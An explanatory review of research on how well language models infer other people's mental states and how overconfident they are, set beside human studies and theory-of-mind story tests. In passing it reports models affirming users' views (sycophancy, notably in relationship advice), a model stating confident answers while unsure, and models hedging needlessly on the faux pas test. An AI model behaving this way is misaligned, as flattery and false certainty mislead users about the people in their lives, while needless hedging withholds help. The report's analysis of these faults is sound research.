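# How well AI systems infer what other people think and feel, and how overconfident they are

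## What it means to predict another mind, and to be too sure

People use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to work out what other people think, feel and mean. Psychologists and computer scientists study how often these interpretations are right and whether the models state them with more certainty than the evidence allows.

A user who messaged a friend on Monday and has had no answer by Thursday might describe the situation to a chatbot and ask what is going on. The reply might predict what the friend believes (that the message needed no answer), feels (overwhelmed, or hurt by something the user wrote), intends (to write back when work calms down) and will do next (answer by the weekend). A model can get some of these right and others wrong, since a friend who is angry may still answer and one who intends to write may never do it.

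*What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists ambiguous situations that people bring to language models, starting with "a delayed text reply." In a May 2026 Elon University survey, 27% of US adults used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, and 53% of those users, or about one US adult in seven, said they turned to it for advice on difficult situations with other people (Imagining the Digital Future Center, *The Rise of AI Companions*, 2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) that people sought personal guidance in roughly 6% of a random sample of 1 million conversations, which also includes questions about jobs and moving house.

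### Attributing a feeling and sharing it

Psychologists call the ability behind such predictions theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs, wants, intentions and feelings to others and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. A mental-state inference is a single judgement about what a particular person believes, wants, intends or feels. Some authors call making such inferences "mentalizing". The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee has one. They used the word "theory" because nobody can observe a mental state directly and because a system of such attributions yields predictions about what others will do.

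Premack and Woodruff's chimpanzee, Sarah, watched short videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas, then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. They thought she had attributed a purpose to the actor, but they took two rival explanations seriously. Sarah might have completed a sequence familiar from her own life, without thinking about what the actor wanted. Or she might have put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would do there. They proposed testing the second explanation by changing the actor, because her choices should stay the same if she was only imagining herself in the cage.

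The same doubt applies to the prediction that the silent friend "will probably answer by the weekend." It may rest on how people generally behave, on what the speaker would do, or on something the speaker knows about her. Any of these can produce a correct prediction, but only information about her gives a reason to predict something different for her than for anyone else.

Premack and Woodruff wanted to know first whether the chimpanzee Sarah made any inferences about what others think. Whether her inferences were correct seemed to them too hard to study yet. Chatbots readily produce sentences about what a friend feels, and the open question is how many of those sentences are true. A tester can score them without settling whether anything inside a model deserves the name "theory of mind". That separate dispute is poorly specified. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory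 of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) complains that researchers have built partial models of the ability without ever formally defining it.

Inferring a feeling also differs from sharing it. *A Quantitative Review of Brain Activation Maps* (Kranewitter and Schurz, 2025) defines mentalizing as the ability to attribute mental states, and empathy as the ability to experience another's emotional state while keeping it distinct from one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* gives the example of someone who concludes that a person is sad because she has a diagnosis of depression. Drawing that conclusion requires knowing about depression but not feeling sad. The entry describes sympathy as concern for the other person, which need not involve a matching feeling either. When a chatbot replies that three days of silence must be painful, the wording is sympathetic, but it is no evidence that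 the model has read the friend correctly. In the Elon survey, 39% of the people who used AI for personal purposes agreed that it "understands me better than most people". That figure measures how many felt understood and doesn't show whether the AI was accurate.

### How a model arrives at a prediction

A language model assigns probabilities to text. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) explains that the model takes the text so far, predicts the next chunk of a word, adds it, and repeats. It learns the patterns it uses from other text. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) lists public information from the internet, other datasets, and text that other models generated. Such a collection is bound to include many stories about friends who didn't answer a message and many opinions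 about why, but it will much less often include what the friend was actually thinking. The model's probabilities are also for words, so a high probability that the next word is "busy" is not the probability that the friend is busy.

In the everyday case, the model also has only the user's account. It can't see the friend's face or hear her tone of voice, and the friend can't dispute what the user says. If the user forgets to mention that the friend started a new job last week, the model lacks the most useful fact.

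A model that has only learned to continue text needs further training, called post-training, to learn to respond to a user as an assistant. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* compares the same model before and after this stage. Post-training commonly includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose the better of two replies and training then makes replies like the chosen ones more likely. Human approval can be combined with other influences. Anthropic, for example, also trains its models towards a written statement of values.

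Approval is a flawed measure here because a rater comparing two replies about a silent friend cannot ask the friend, and can only judge which reply seems more perceptive, kinder or more useful. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters also reward confident answers over hedged ones, but it takes no measurements of its own. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy, the tendency to affirm whatever the user already thinks, if agreeing replies are overrepresented among the highly rewarded ones.

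In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) calculated how often the reply people preferred was more validating than its rival, minus how often it was less validating, in three collections of human choices. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users of an open website vote, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three. This is a weaker preference than the usual story about flattery suggests. But the gaps were larger for contested claims about moral or interpersonal matters, which are probably the nearest thing in the data to a worry about a friend, at 14.7, 19.6 and 3.3 points respectively.

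Models therefore seem to face some pressure to agree with the user's own reading, though how much varies a lot with who does the rating. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes from Anthropic's guidance study, an automatic classifier also found sycophantic behaviour in actual use, in 9% of guidance conversations overall and 25% of those about relationships. But neither the preference gaps nor the classifier's figures show that raters reward confidence itself, since a model can agree tentatively or contradict the user confidently.

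### What counts as the right answer

To score a prediction about the friend, a tester needs an answer key, meaning whatever the test counts as correct. Researchers use four main kinds.

An answer key is most certain when the author of a story sets the facts. In the false-belief test, for instance, a character misses a change that the reader knows about, and the reader must predict that the character will act on the outdated belief. Sarah's test worked the same way, since the experimenters had staged the scenes. No author decides what a real friend thinks, however, and a model that does well on such stories may mainly have learned how such stories go. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, observe that tests of theory of mind in language models typically rely on predefined answers, and so are of little use for social events that lack a definitive one.

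When no author can set the facts, a tester can use the judgement of experts or the agreement of several observers. These provide third-person labels, which are descriptions of a mental state by someone other than the person who had it. Suppose five psychologists read the user's story and agree that the friend is avoiding a conflict. Their agreement shows that this is a natural reading of the story, but it is much weaker evidence that the reading is true, because all five read the same one-sided account. If the account misled them, a model that agrees with them makes the same mistake.

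The friend's own description of her state is a first-person label, and it is hard to think of a better authority on her feelings. But even a sincere report can be wrong. She may believe that she was busy when she was putting off an awkward conversation, and a month later she may no longer remember which it was. The Stanford entry describes the old Cartesian view that a person has direct and infallible access to her own mind, in which case only dishonesty could make her report wrong. Dishonesty, or just tact, is also common, and many people would write "Sorry, mad week" whether they had been busy or avoiding someone. A tester who relies on such a report will mark "she was avoiding you" as wrong even if it was right.

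Anyone can check later behaviour, such as whether the friend answers by Sunday. It is the natural way to score a forecast of what she will do, but a poor way to score an explanation of why she did it, since a reply on Saturday fits both a busy week and a quarrel that has ended. The prediction can also change the outcome. A user who hears that the friend is hurt may apologise, and the friend then responds to the apology.

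These keys can disagree about the same person. If a model attributes the silence to avoidance, the psychologists may agree while the friend does not, and her reply on Saturday fits either explanation. Calling a model accurate therefore means little unless we know which key the tester used.

### Confidence and calibration

A model's confidence is the stated or implied probability that its answer is right. The model may state it as a percentage or with a phrase such as "almost certainly". It may also imply high confidence by giving advice that makes sense only if the answer is right, such as telling the user to apologise.

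Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model gives each of 100 silent friends a 70% chance of answering within a week. If 70 of them answer, the model is well calibrated. If only 50 do, it is overconfident, and if 90 do, it is underconfident. A single case can't show which of these is true, because a friend who doesn't answer may be one of the 30 who stay silent even when the model is well calibrated.

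A calibrated model may still have no insight into the person. If 70% of all friends in this position answer within a week, 70% is the base rate, meaning how often people in the relevant group respond, before anything is known about the individual. A model that gives 70% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its prediction contains no information specific to this friend. This is one reason researchers also use scoring formulas that give credit for telling cases apart. A measure of calibration is also only as reliable as the answers used to check the predictions. Researchers can easily check whether the friend wrote within a week, but to check a prediction that she feels hurt, they need some way to establish what she feels.

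### Three forms of overconfidence

Overconfidence is confidence higher than accuracy or the available evidence warrants. The most familiar form is a stated probability that is too high, for example when a model gives each prediction in a set a 90% chance of being right and only 60% of them come true. Detecting this requires both the model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes.

A model can also be overconfident without stating any number, by presenting one reading as settled. On Thursday, the friend could be busy, she could be hurt, or she could have written a reply in her head and forgotten to send it. The situation is underdetermined because the evidence fits all of these incompatible readings. Yuan and colleagues use the term "interpretive closure" for treating one such reading as established. This is a fault even if the reading later proves correct, because the user's account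 did not justify settling on it at the time. Adding "maybe" does not fix the problem if all the advice that follows assumes a single reading.

People who describe a model can also be overconfident, claiming an ability that the test does not support. A reader could easily make this mistake with Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) after seeing only that Opus 5 got nearly full marks on a test named "Overconfidence". In the test, a teammate supplies a faulty command for an unfamiliar software tool and asks for something similar, and the model should read the documentation before it runs anything. As Anthropic's description makes plain, this covers one habit in one kind of software work. The same document reports that Opus 5 gave confident answers while it was unsure, and did so more often than Anthropic had expected.

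The term "theory of mind" can lead to the same error. Kranewitter and Schurz describe an earlier analysis in which they grouped human brain-imaging studies by the activity each task produced. Stories about false beliefs were grouped with strategic games, while a task that asks people to judge complex mental states from faces was grouped with watching others in pain. If tasks under one heading differ that much in people, a high score on one is weak evidence about the rest, and even weaker evidence about the silent friend.

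Underconfidence, the opposite error, also does harm. If the user has mentioned that the friend's mother died on Tuesday, a reply that lists eight possible reasons for the silence without ranking them is unhelpful, and may leave the user worrying about the wrong one. Holding back can also mean giving fewer correct answers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and so gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Caution can also be mistaken for skill. In another test in the Opus 5 document, a model investigates a failing computer job, and the right response is always to leave the machines alone. An older model, Opus 4.7, scored higher on this test than the more capable Mythos 5, which Anthropic attributes to Opus 4.7's general hesitancy rather than more thorough work. A test made up only of unanswerable questions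 about silent friends would have the same flaw, because a model that never committed to an answer would get full marks.

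## How accurate and how confident people are about each other

Psychologists have tested for decades how well people infer each other's thoughts and feelings. The results are an obvious but low standard for language models. People are often wrong about strangers and only somewhat more accurate about those closest to them, and in many of the tests they are far too confident.

### Predicting one particular person

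Dunning, Griffin and colleagues (1990), in *The overconfidence effect in social prediction*, ran five studies in which people predicted how a specific peer would respond to a situation and estimated the probability that each prediction was correct. Each situation offered exactly two responses, so random guesses would be right half the time. The situations included hypothetical dilemmas, staged events in a laboratory and everyday behaviour. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Overconfidence* (2016), some students made predictions about someone they had just met and interviewed, and others about their roommate. The researchers checked the predictions against the other student's own responses.

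Participants were overconfident about both strangers and roommates. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, confidence exceeded accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 percent across more than 10,000 judgments, including those from related studies and people's predictions about themselves. If that means percentage points, people who were 80% sure on average were right about 65% to 70% of the time.

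Dunning and colleagues traced the gap to high confidence and to predictions that went against the base rate. The surer people were, the more overconfident they generally were. To see why going against the base rate is risky, suppose that 80% of students would lend their notes to a classmate, but a participant finds one student brusque and predicts that he would refuse. Even 70% confidence in that prediction would be justified only if brusqueness were about nine times as common among students who refuse as among those who lend, and first impressions are rarely that informative. Participants who went against the base rate, knowingly or not, were often wrong, and their stated confidence did not allow for this.

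People may not mean the percentages they state, so in the fifth study Dunning and colleagues let participants bet either on their own prediction or on a chance event. Someone who is really 80% sure should choose the prediction over a 70% chance, but switch if the chance rises to 90%. The researchers concluded that the stated probabilities were a valid measure of confidence.

A weakness of this check is that a student who feels he knows his roommate may bet on his prediction even if he is no surer of it than of the alternative. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, reports that people who feel knowledgeable about a subject prefer to bet on their beliefs about it rather than on a chance event they consider equally likely.

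Tversky also proposes that striking but thin evidence makes people overconfident because they react too much to the strength of evidence, such as the warmth of a letter of recommendation, and too little to its weight, such as the credibility of the letter's writer. Tversky and Griffin tested this with prisoner's dilemma games, in which each of two players chooses whether to cooperate with the other or take advantage. Participants were overconfident in predicting the choices of someone they had met briefly, but slightly underconfident in predicting their own, for which they had much more evidence. A user's story about a silent friend is more like the brief meeting, because it can be vivid but is still only one person's account.

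### Knowing someone for longer

*Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception* (Swann and Gill, 1997) tested how well people knew their partners in couples who had been dating for between three weeks and six years. One partner answered questionnaires about sexual history, self-esteem, abilities and favourite activities, and the other predicted the answers. The predictors' average confidence was between 78% and 82%. The correlation between predicted and actual answers, where 1 would be a perfect match, averaged between 0.51 and 0.59. Part of this accuracy came from knowing what people in general are like, since the correlations were still between 0.24 and 0.49 when the predictions were compared with the answers of someone else's partner, chosen at random.

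Confidence was related to accuracy on the self-esteem questionnaire but had little relation to it on the other three. People who were more involved in the relationship were more confident on all four questionnaires but not reliably more accurate on any. Most of the analyses included only 57 couples, so they could have missed a modest link between confidence and accuracy, and Dunning and colleagues did find one in their own data. But Swann and Gill found a pattern similar to the one in couples when they followed college roommates over time.

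Their explanation is that people become confident when they have a detailed picture of someone, and irrelevant details add to that picture just as relevant ones do. Someone who learns that a partner gives to charity and goes to church may feel surer that the partner has had few previous relationships, although those facts are unrelated to the number of relationships.

In an experiment in *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018), participants predicted how their romantic partner and a stranger from another couple had rated 21 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Participants given no special instructions matched an average of 4.6 of their partner's ratings exactly, but thought they had matched 13.4. For the stranger, they matched 3.4 and thought they had matched 8.3. They therefore matched about one more rating for their partner than for the stranger, but thought they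 had matched about five more.

Exact matches are a strict measure, since a near miss counts as a failure and random guessing would get only three right. Correlations, which give credit for near misses, were 0.33 for partners and 0.07 for strangers. So people knew something about their partners, but much less than they believed.

People are overconfident on some tasks but not others. In the same series, Eyal and colleagues gave participants standard tests, such as naming the emotion in a photograph of a posed face. One group of American students averaged 18.9 out of 24 and guessed they had scored 17.3. When participants judged whether people on video were lying, they scored 4.9 out of 10, no better than chance, and thought they had scored 6.4. A researcher comparing a model with people could therefore make people look underconfident or overconfident by choosing a different task.

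### Guessing thoughts as they occur

Opinions and tastes are fairly stable, but a user who asks what a friend meant usually wants to know about a passing thought. The psychologist William Ickes developed a way to test how well people infer such thoughts, an ability he calls empathic accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* describes it as how well people infer the specific content of another person's thoughts and feelings, whatever process they use.

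In Ickes's method, researchers record someone in a conversation. That person then watches the recording, which stops at certain points, and reports what they were thinking or feeling at each one. An observer watches the same recording, stopped at the same points, and guesses what the person was thinking or feeling. The observer may be the other person in the conversation or a stranger who sees only the recording. Independent coders then compare each guess with the report and rate the match on a three- or four-point scale. A half-right guess earns partial credit, so the scores are not directly comparable with the number of exact matches on a questionnaire.

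This test scores observers against the person's own report of what they thought or felt, so it has the weaknesses of any self-report. In another test, the person and the observer each move a dial to show how positive or negative the person felt from moment to moment. When a researcher gave the same people both tests, their scores on the two were uncorrelated, so someone who can follow a change of mood may still not know what it is about.

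Work with Ickes's method suggests that observers learn more from what people say than from their faces and posture. This favors a program that sees only text, but only if the text contains the other person's own words, which a user's summary of a quarrel may not. Wanting a particular answer can also make people less accurate. People who felt threatened while their partner discussed how attractive other people were became less accurate about that partner's thoughts.

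Researchers have found few traits that reliably go with accuracy in inferring what others think and feel. *It Takes Two*, which used continuous ratings of emotion, found that observers who tended to share other people's feelings were more accurate only when the person they watched was expressive. If accuracy depends this much on the person being read, a single figure for how well people read minds will not be very informative.

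### Imagining and asking

In tests by Eyal and colleagues, imagining being in another person's place did not reliably improve people's accuracy about that person, although this is the usual advice to someone who can't understand a friend. The researchers had expected an improvement, and kept trying new tasks because they didn't reliably find one. When they described the tests to 336 people, about 68% also expected accuracy to improve.

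In 24 experiments, researchers asked one group to put themselves in another person's shoes and gave a control group no such instruction. The tasks ranged from reading faces and spotting fake smiles to predicting a spouse's tastes. In the tests with faces, postures and videos, the instructed group worked longer and reported trying harder to take the other person's perspective. Across these experiments and a final one, the instructed group was slightly less accurate than the control group, by 0.23 standard deviations. The individual results were inconsistent, so the evidence that the instruction doesn't help is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. Because the control groups were also trying to work out what someone else thought, the experiments show that extra effort to imagine the person doesn't reliably improve accuracy, but not that people should stop thinking about each other's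 perspectives.

Imagining did make people rely less on their own point of view. In a false-belief story, for example, participants became less likely to expect a character to know what only the participants knew. But relying less on one's own view helps only if what replaces it is more accurate, and one's own view is often a good guide to the views of someone similar. Eyal and colleagues cite a study by Hoch in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed they agreed completely.

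The final experiment included 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements. Some predictors could use any strategy, and some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. The partners answered in conversation and gave their numerical ratings later, in a different room, so the predictors who had asked still had to turn what they heard into a number.

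| What the predictor did | Exactly right, of 20 | Thought they had right |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 13.53 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 14.45 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Asking about everything raised the number of exact matches by about three-quarters and the correlation between predicted and actual ratings from 0.50 to 0.81. Yet people who had just heard the answers were not much more confident than people who had only imagined them, and every group greatly overestimated its score.

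Eyal and colleagues say that imagining the partner's day raised confidence while lowering accuracy, but the evidence that it raised confidence is weak. Participants who imagined it estimated that they had slightly more correct answers but rated their confidence slightly lower on a separate scale from 0 to 10, and neither measure differed reliably across the groups. In the earlier experiments with faces and videos, imagining had lowered confidence.

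Asking helped only with the statements that the couple had discussed, which is unsurprising because the questionnaire was designed to keep its statements unrelated. The conversation may also have changed some opinions, since couples who discussed every statement ended up agreeing with each other more than couples in the control group.

*Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness* (Payne, Bird and Catmur, 2025) supports the general point, although its participants could not question the person directly. Americans saw a real survey respondent's answer to one political or social statement and predicted that person's answer to another. The researchers then corrected some of the wrong predictions. These corrections improved later predictions about the same respondent, whether or not the participant shared the respondent's views, but did not improve predictions about other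 members of the same group. They also helped participants judge how far to trust their predictions about people they disagreed with. The researchers deliberately chose respondents who had given the most common answers, so the study provides little evidence about unusual people.

Both studies suggest that one more fact from or about the friend will usually improve a prediction more than thinking about her longer. Neither study tested a language model, but a model that writes a longer analysis of the same short account gains no new facts about her. It would probably do better to ask the user what the friend's last message said, or to suggest asking the friend.

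A model might beat people at these tasks without understanding any individual. People lose accuracy by predicting against base rates, so a program that always predicted the most common response could outscore them, but it would be wrong about everyone who responded differently. A model that only matched people would also be unreliable. If it performed exactly like the couples who used any strategy they liked, it would get about five of 20 answers right and estimate that it had 12 or 13 right.

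## Story tests with a fixed correct answer

Most tests of whether language models can infer mental states use short stories whose writers set the correct answers. The strongest models now match or beat people on many of these tests. How much these results mean depends on how the testers design and score the questions.

### Sally, Anne and Maxi

In the Sally–Anne test, a child watches a scene with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. A child who points to the box is answering from his own knowledge of where the marble is.

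Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used the test in 1985 to study autism. Correct answers came from 23 of 27 children with no diagnosis and 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome, but only 4 of 20 autistic children. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner had introduced the method two years earlier with a story about Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolate to another cupboard while he is at the playground. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues recount in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that none of the children aged three to four chose the right cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

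One correct answer is weak evidence when there are only two places to choose from, so testers add control stories. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, used a control in which the second character moves a different object, and the owner of the first object should still look where she left it. This catches a solver that always names the last place in the story, but not one that always names the first. A language model may also have memorised these stories and their answers, which are widely available online.

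### Kosinski's claim

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that recent language models could solve false-belief tests without being trained to. He suggested that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of learning language. His 2024 version used 40 new tasks. Each had eight scenarios, including controls, and a model had to answer all eight correctly to get credit for the task. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do, and older models solved none.

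Marking this strict makes luck and the crudest shortcuts unlikely explanations, but others remain possible. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (2025), a reply to Kosinski, Pang and colleagues recommend treating models as researchers treat animals, and checking whether associative learning could produce the same answers. Premack and Woodruff had the same doubt about the chimpanzee Sarah. Pang and colleagues do not claim that association explains GPT-4's score, but they want the case for theory of mind to rest on several kinds of evidence. Other critics found that small changes to the stories made many models fail.

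The comparison with six-year-olds can also mislead. Strachan and colleagues point out that the test is hard for people because they must set aside their own knowledge of where the object is. A language model has no view of the room to set aside, so the test may not be hard for it in the same way. If so, a model that passes may not have the other social abilities of a child who passes.

### Hints, irony and strange stories

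Strachan and colleagues gave people and models five tests, including one of false belief. In total, 1,907 people took part, 250 of them in the main comparison. GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B each took every test 15 times in separate chats. Four of the tests were already public, so the researchers also wrote new stories for them to prevent a model from doing well just by repeating answers from its training data.

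A hint story ends with an indirect request. For example, a friend remarks that it is a bit hot while you are standing next to a closed window. To score the point, the test-taker must say both what she means and what she wants you to do. In the original test, the examiner asks a follow-up question if the first answer is incomplete. Strachan and colleagues allowed only one attempt, so their scoring is a little stricter than in older studies.

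In an irony story, a character makes a remark and the test-taker decides whether the character believes it. For example, "Lovely weather" is ironic when said in a downpour. The set also includes sincere remarks, so a model that labels every remark ironic loses points. GPT-3.5 recognised every sincere remark but missed some of the ironic ones, while LLaMA2-70B made mistakes on both.

The "strange stories" are harder to mark because test-takers answer in their own words. In each story, a character says something untrue, perhaps as a lie, a joke or a bluff, and the test-taker explains why. An answer earns zero, one or two points, depending on how complete it is and whether it refers to what the character thinks or wants. Human markers scored all the tests. When two of them marked the same answers independently, they initially agreed more than 95% of the time.

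People and models both had nearly perfect scores on the false-belief test. GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony, hints and strange stories, most clearly on strange stories. It did about as well on new stories as on published ones, which is good evidence that it was not reciting memorized answers. GPT-3.5 matched people on hints and strange stories, and LLaMA2-70B scored below them on all but the false-belief test and one other.

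### The faux pas test

The ranking reversed on the other test, the faux pas test. In one of its stories, Jill has just moved house and put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The tester asks whether anyone said something they shouldn't have and what it was, then asks a question to check comprehension. The last question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The correct answer to this last question is no in every story.

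Under the original rules, a test-taker must get all four questions right. Strachan and colleagues counted only the last question, because it concerns the speaker's mind and because several people had answered "no" to the first, reasonably arguing that a speaker who forgot something is not to blame. GPT-4 scored well below people, and GPT-3.5 got almost nothing right. LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest model, had a perfect score in all but one run.

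The GPT models understood that Jill would be hurt. But when asked whether Lisa knew about the curtains, they usually replied that the story did not make this clear. Only two of 349 responses claimed the speaker had known. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, they might come up with several possibilities without ranking them, or they might rank them correctly and still refuse to commit to the most likely one.

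The researchers then asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or did not know, and GPT-4 chose "did not know" every time. It could evidently tell which reading was likelier, and had failed earlier because it was too reluctant to commit to an answer. Calling it unclear whether Lisa knew is too cautious. Her own words are strong evidence that she didn't, since it makes little sense to hope that someone will replace curtains you know are new.

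A model that assumed ignorance in every story would also have got full marks, because "did not know" was always the right answer. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote six more stories with three endings each. In one story, Amanda meets Michael at a school reunion. He used to be an awkward boy who wrote poetry. In the first ending, she tells him she hopes the awkward poet from her English class isn't coming, which suggests she hasn't recognised him. In the second, she asks him where the bar is, which doesn't suggest either way. In the third, she asks whether he still writes poetry, which suggests she has recognised him.

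GPT-4's answers changed with the ending, as people's did. LLaMA2-70B's answers did not differ reliably between the question about the bar and the question about poetry, so its near-perfect score on the original test was probably due in large part to a tendency to assume ignorance. The model also reported an offensive remark in every story, including those where nobody had made one.

GPT-4 was still more hesitant than people, even though the question asked only what was more likely. When the speaker's words implied that she knew, GPT-4 was too cautious. It was unsure in 17 of 90 answers, while none of 298 people were. When her words gave no clue, GPT-4 was unsure in 42 of 90 answers, compared with only 28 of 303 from people. Here GPT-4's hesitation seems more justified than people's readiness to choose.

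Strachan and colleagues suspect that the caution came from OpenAI's efforts to stop its models from making things up, but they could not check this from outside the company. They collected the data in 2023, so the result may not apply to today's chatbots.

### Beliefs about beliefs

People also have beliefs about other people's beliefs. Ana may think that Ben hopes that Carla doesn't know about the party. Researchers call the number of mental states in such a chain its order, so this example is third-order. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested chains of two to six mental states in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, first released in 2024.

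The test had seven stories of about 200 words, each with three to five characters, and 20 true-or-false statements about each story. Half of the statements were about mental states. The other half were about plain facts and had similar grammatical complexity, to check whether a person or model could follow long sentences. 29,259 people each judged a single statement. For the models, the researchers added up the probabilities of "true" in its various spellings, did the same for "false", and took the larger total as the answer.

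| Order | People | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 82% | 73% | 79% |
| 5 | 98% | 82% | 77% |
| 6 | 82% | 93% | 71% |
| All | 90% | 89% | 84% |

Both models came close to people overall, and other models did far worse. Google's LaMDA answered "true" to everything and so scored 50%. GPT-4 and people both did better on the factual statements, getting 94% and 97.5% right, so the mental states added some difficulty beyond that of the sentences themselves.

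The data from Street and colleagues do not support the claim in their summary that GPT-4 exceeds adult performance at the sixth order. GPT-4 was right in 52 of 56 trials and people in 46, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 56 trials also came from only 14 statements, each presented in four ways. People and GPT-4 differed reliably only at the fifth order, where people did better.

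The human scores are also based on the majority verdict for each statement. The majority can be right even when many individuals are wrong, so an average adult might well have scored lower, which would make GPT-4 look better. The study supports the conclusion that GPT-4 was roughly as accurate as the majority verdict of a group of adults on a small set of statements.

### Newer and larger tests

Later researchers wanted more varied questions that models could not have seen. Van Duijn and colleagues describe ToMBench, which Chen and colleagues wrote from scratch in English and Chinese in 2024. Its 2,860 questions cover eight kinds of task and 31 social abilities. New questions solve the problem of memorised answers only for a while, because later models can train on a test once it is public.

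*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models released from July 2023 to late 2025 on 8,513 multiple-choice questions in 46 kinds of task. Each question has four options, so guessing would get 25% right. Meta's Llama 2 models, from 2023, scored between 45% and 55%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored above 80%.

Most models did best on questions about emotions, desires and non-literal language, mostly scoring between 80% and 95%. On questions about a character who still wants something after her plans are interrupted, the average was about 95%. The worst results by far were on questions about what another person can see from where they are, with a median score of about 20%. That is below chance, so the models must often have chosen a particular wrong option, perhaps the scene as it looks from the wrong side.

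GPT-5.1 shows the same unevenness. It got 96% on questions about hidden emotions, such as what a boy really feels when the class laughs at his essay and he laughs along, but only 62% on questions about whether a character knows something, based on what the character could see. Children usually learn the second skill first. Tong and colleagues infer that models pick up patterns in language without the grounding in perception that people have.

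That may be right, but the instructions probably contributed. The researchers told the models to answer with a single letter and not to reason in writing. Working out how a scene looks from across a table takes several steps, so this rule may have hurt performance most on these questions.

More reasoning does not always help, though. Van Duijn and colleagues report that Gong and colleagues (2026) compared models on three other story tests, including ToMBench, and found that accuracy tended to fall as the reasoning got longer. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini could make them worse, and nobody yet knows why. Kim and colleagues (2025) had more success by having models write down several hypotheses about a character's mind and reweigh them as the character acts. These models outperformed leading reasoning models on several tests, with shorter reasoning.

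CogToM has no human score to compare with these results, because no separate group of people took the test, but it does have data on how often its annotators agreed. Two trained graduate students answered most of the questions independently, and a member of the research team settled disputes or discarded the question. The annotators almost always agreed on the questions about what others can see, so the models' failure on those reflects a real gap between models and people. On stories in which one character is wrong about what another believes, the two students chose the same answer only 72% of the time. The final answer key gives a single correct answer to both kinds of question, even though people find the second kind much less obvious.

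GPT-5.1 also drafted the questions and proposed the answers for most of the tasks, which could have given it an advantage. If so, the advantage was small, since Alibaba's Qwen3-235B did about as well. Models released since late 2025 may have closed some of the gaps. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that frontier models now perform as well as people across different tests, but the studies they cite for that claim are from 2023 and 2024.

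### Emotional-intelligence tests

Emotional-intelligence tests also use short stories, but their correct answers are less certain than the one for Sally's marble. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five of these tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the studies that first validated the tests.

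| Test | Task | Source of the answer key | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Name the emotion a character most likely feels | Theory of how appraisals lead to emotions | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name two emotions from a longer description | Theory and research on the signs of each emotion | 67% | 85% |
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone upset | Experts | 52% | 78% |
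| GECo Regulation | Choose two thoughts for coping with one's own emotion | Classification of helpful and harmful strategies | 56% | 86% |
| GECo Management | Choose how to respond to a colleague's or client's emotion | Conflict-management theory | 45% | 75% |

In one STEU question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether he is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The answer key is based on appraisal theory, which holds that a person's own evaluation of an event shapes the emotion they feel. Relief is the correct answer because something bad has ended. A real Alfonso might feel regret because he had meant to make peace with her, but the test-taker only has to pick the most likely emotion. That requires knowing how people usually respond, which is close to knowing a base rate.

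Other tests base scores on what most people answer. One way of scoring the Mayer–Salovey–Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test gives an answer more credit the more people in a large reference group chose it, so someone who notices what most people miss loses points. This kind of scoring should suit language models fairly well, because they learn from what very large numbers of people have written.

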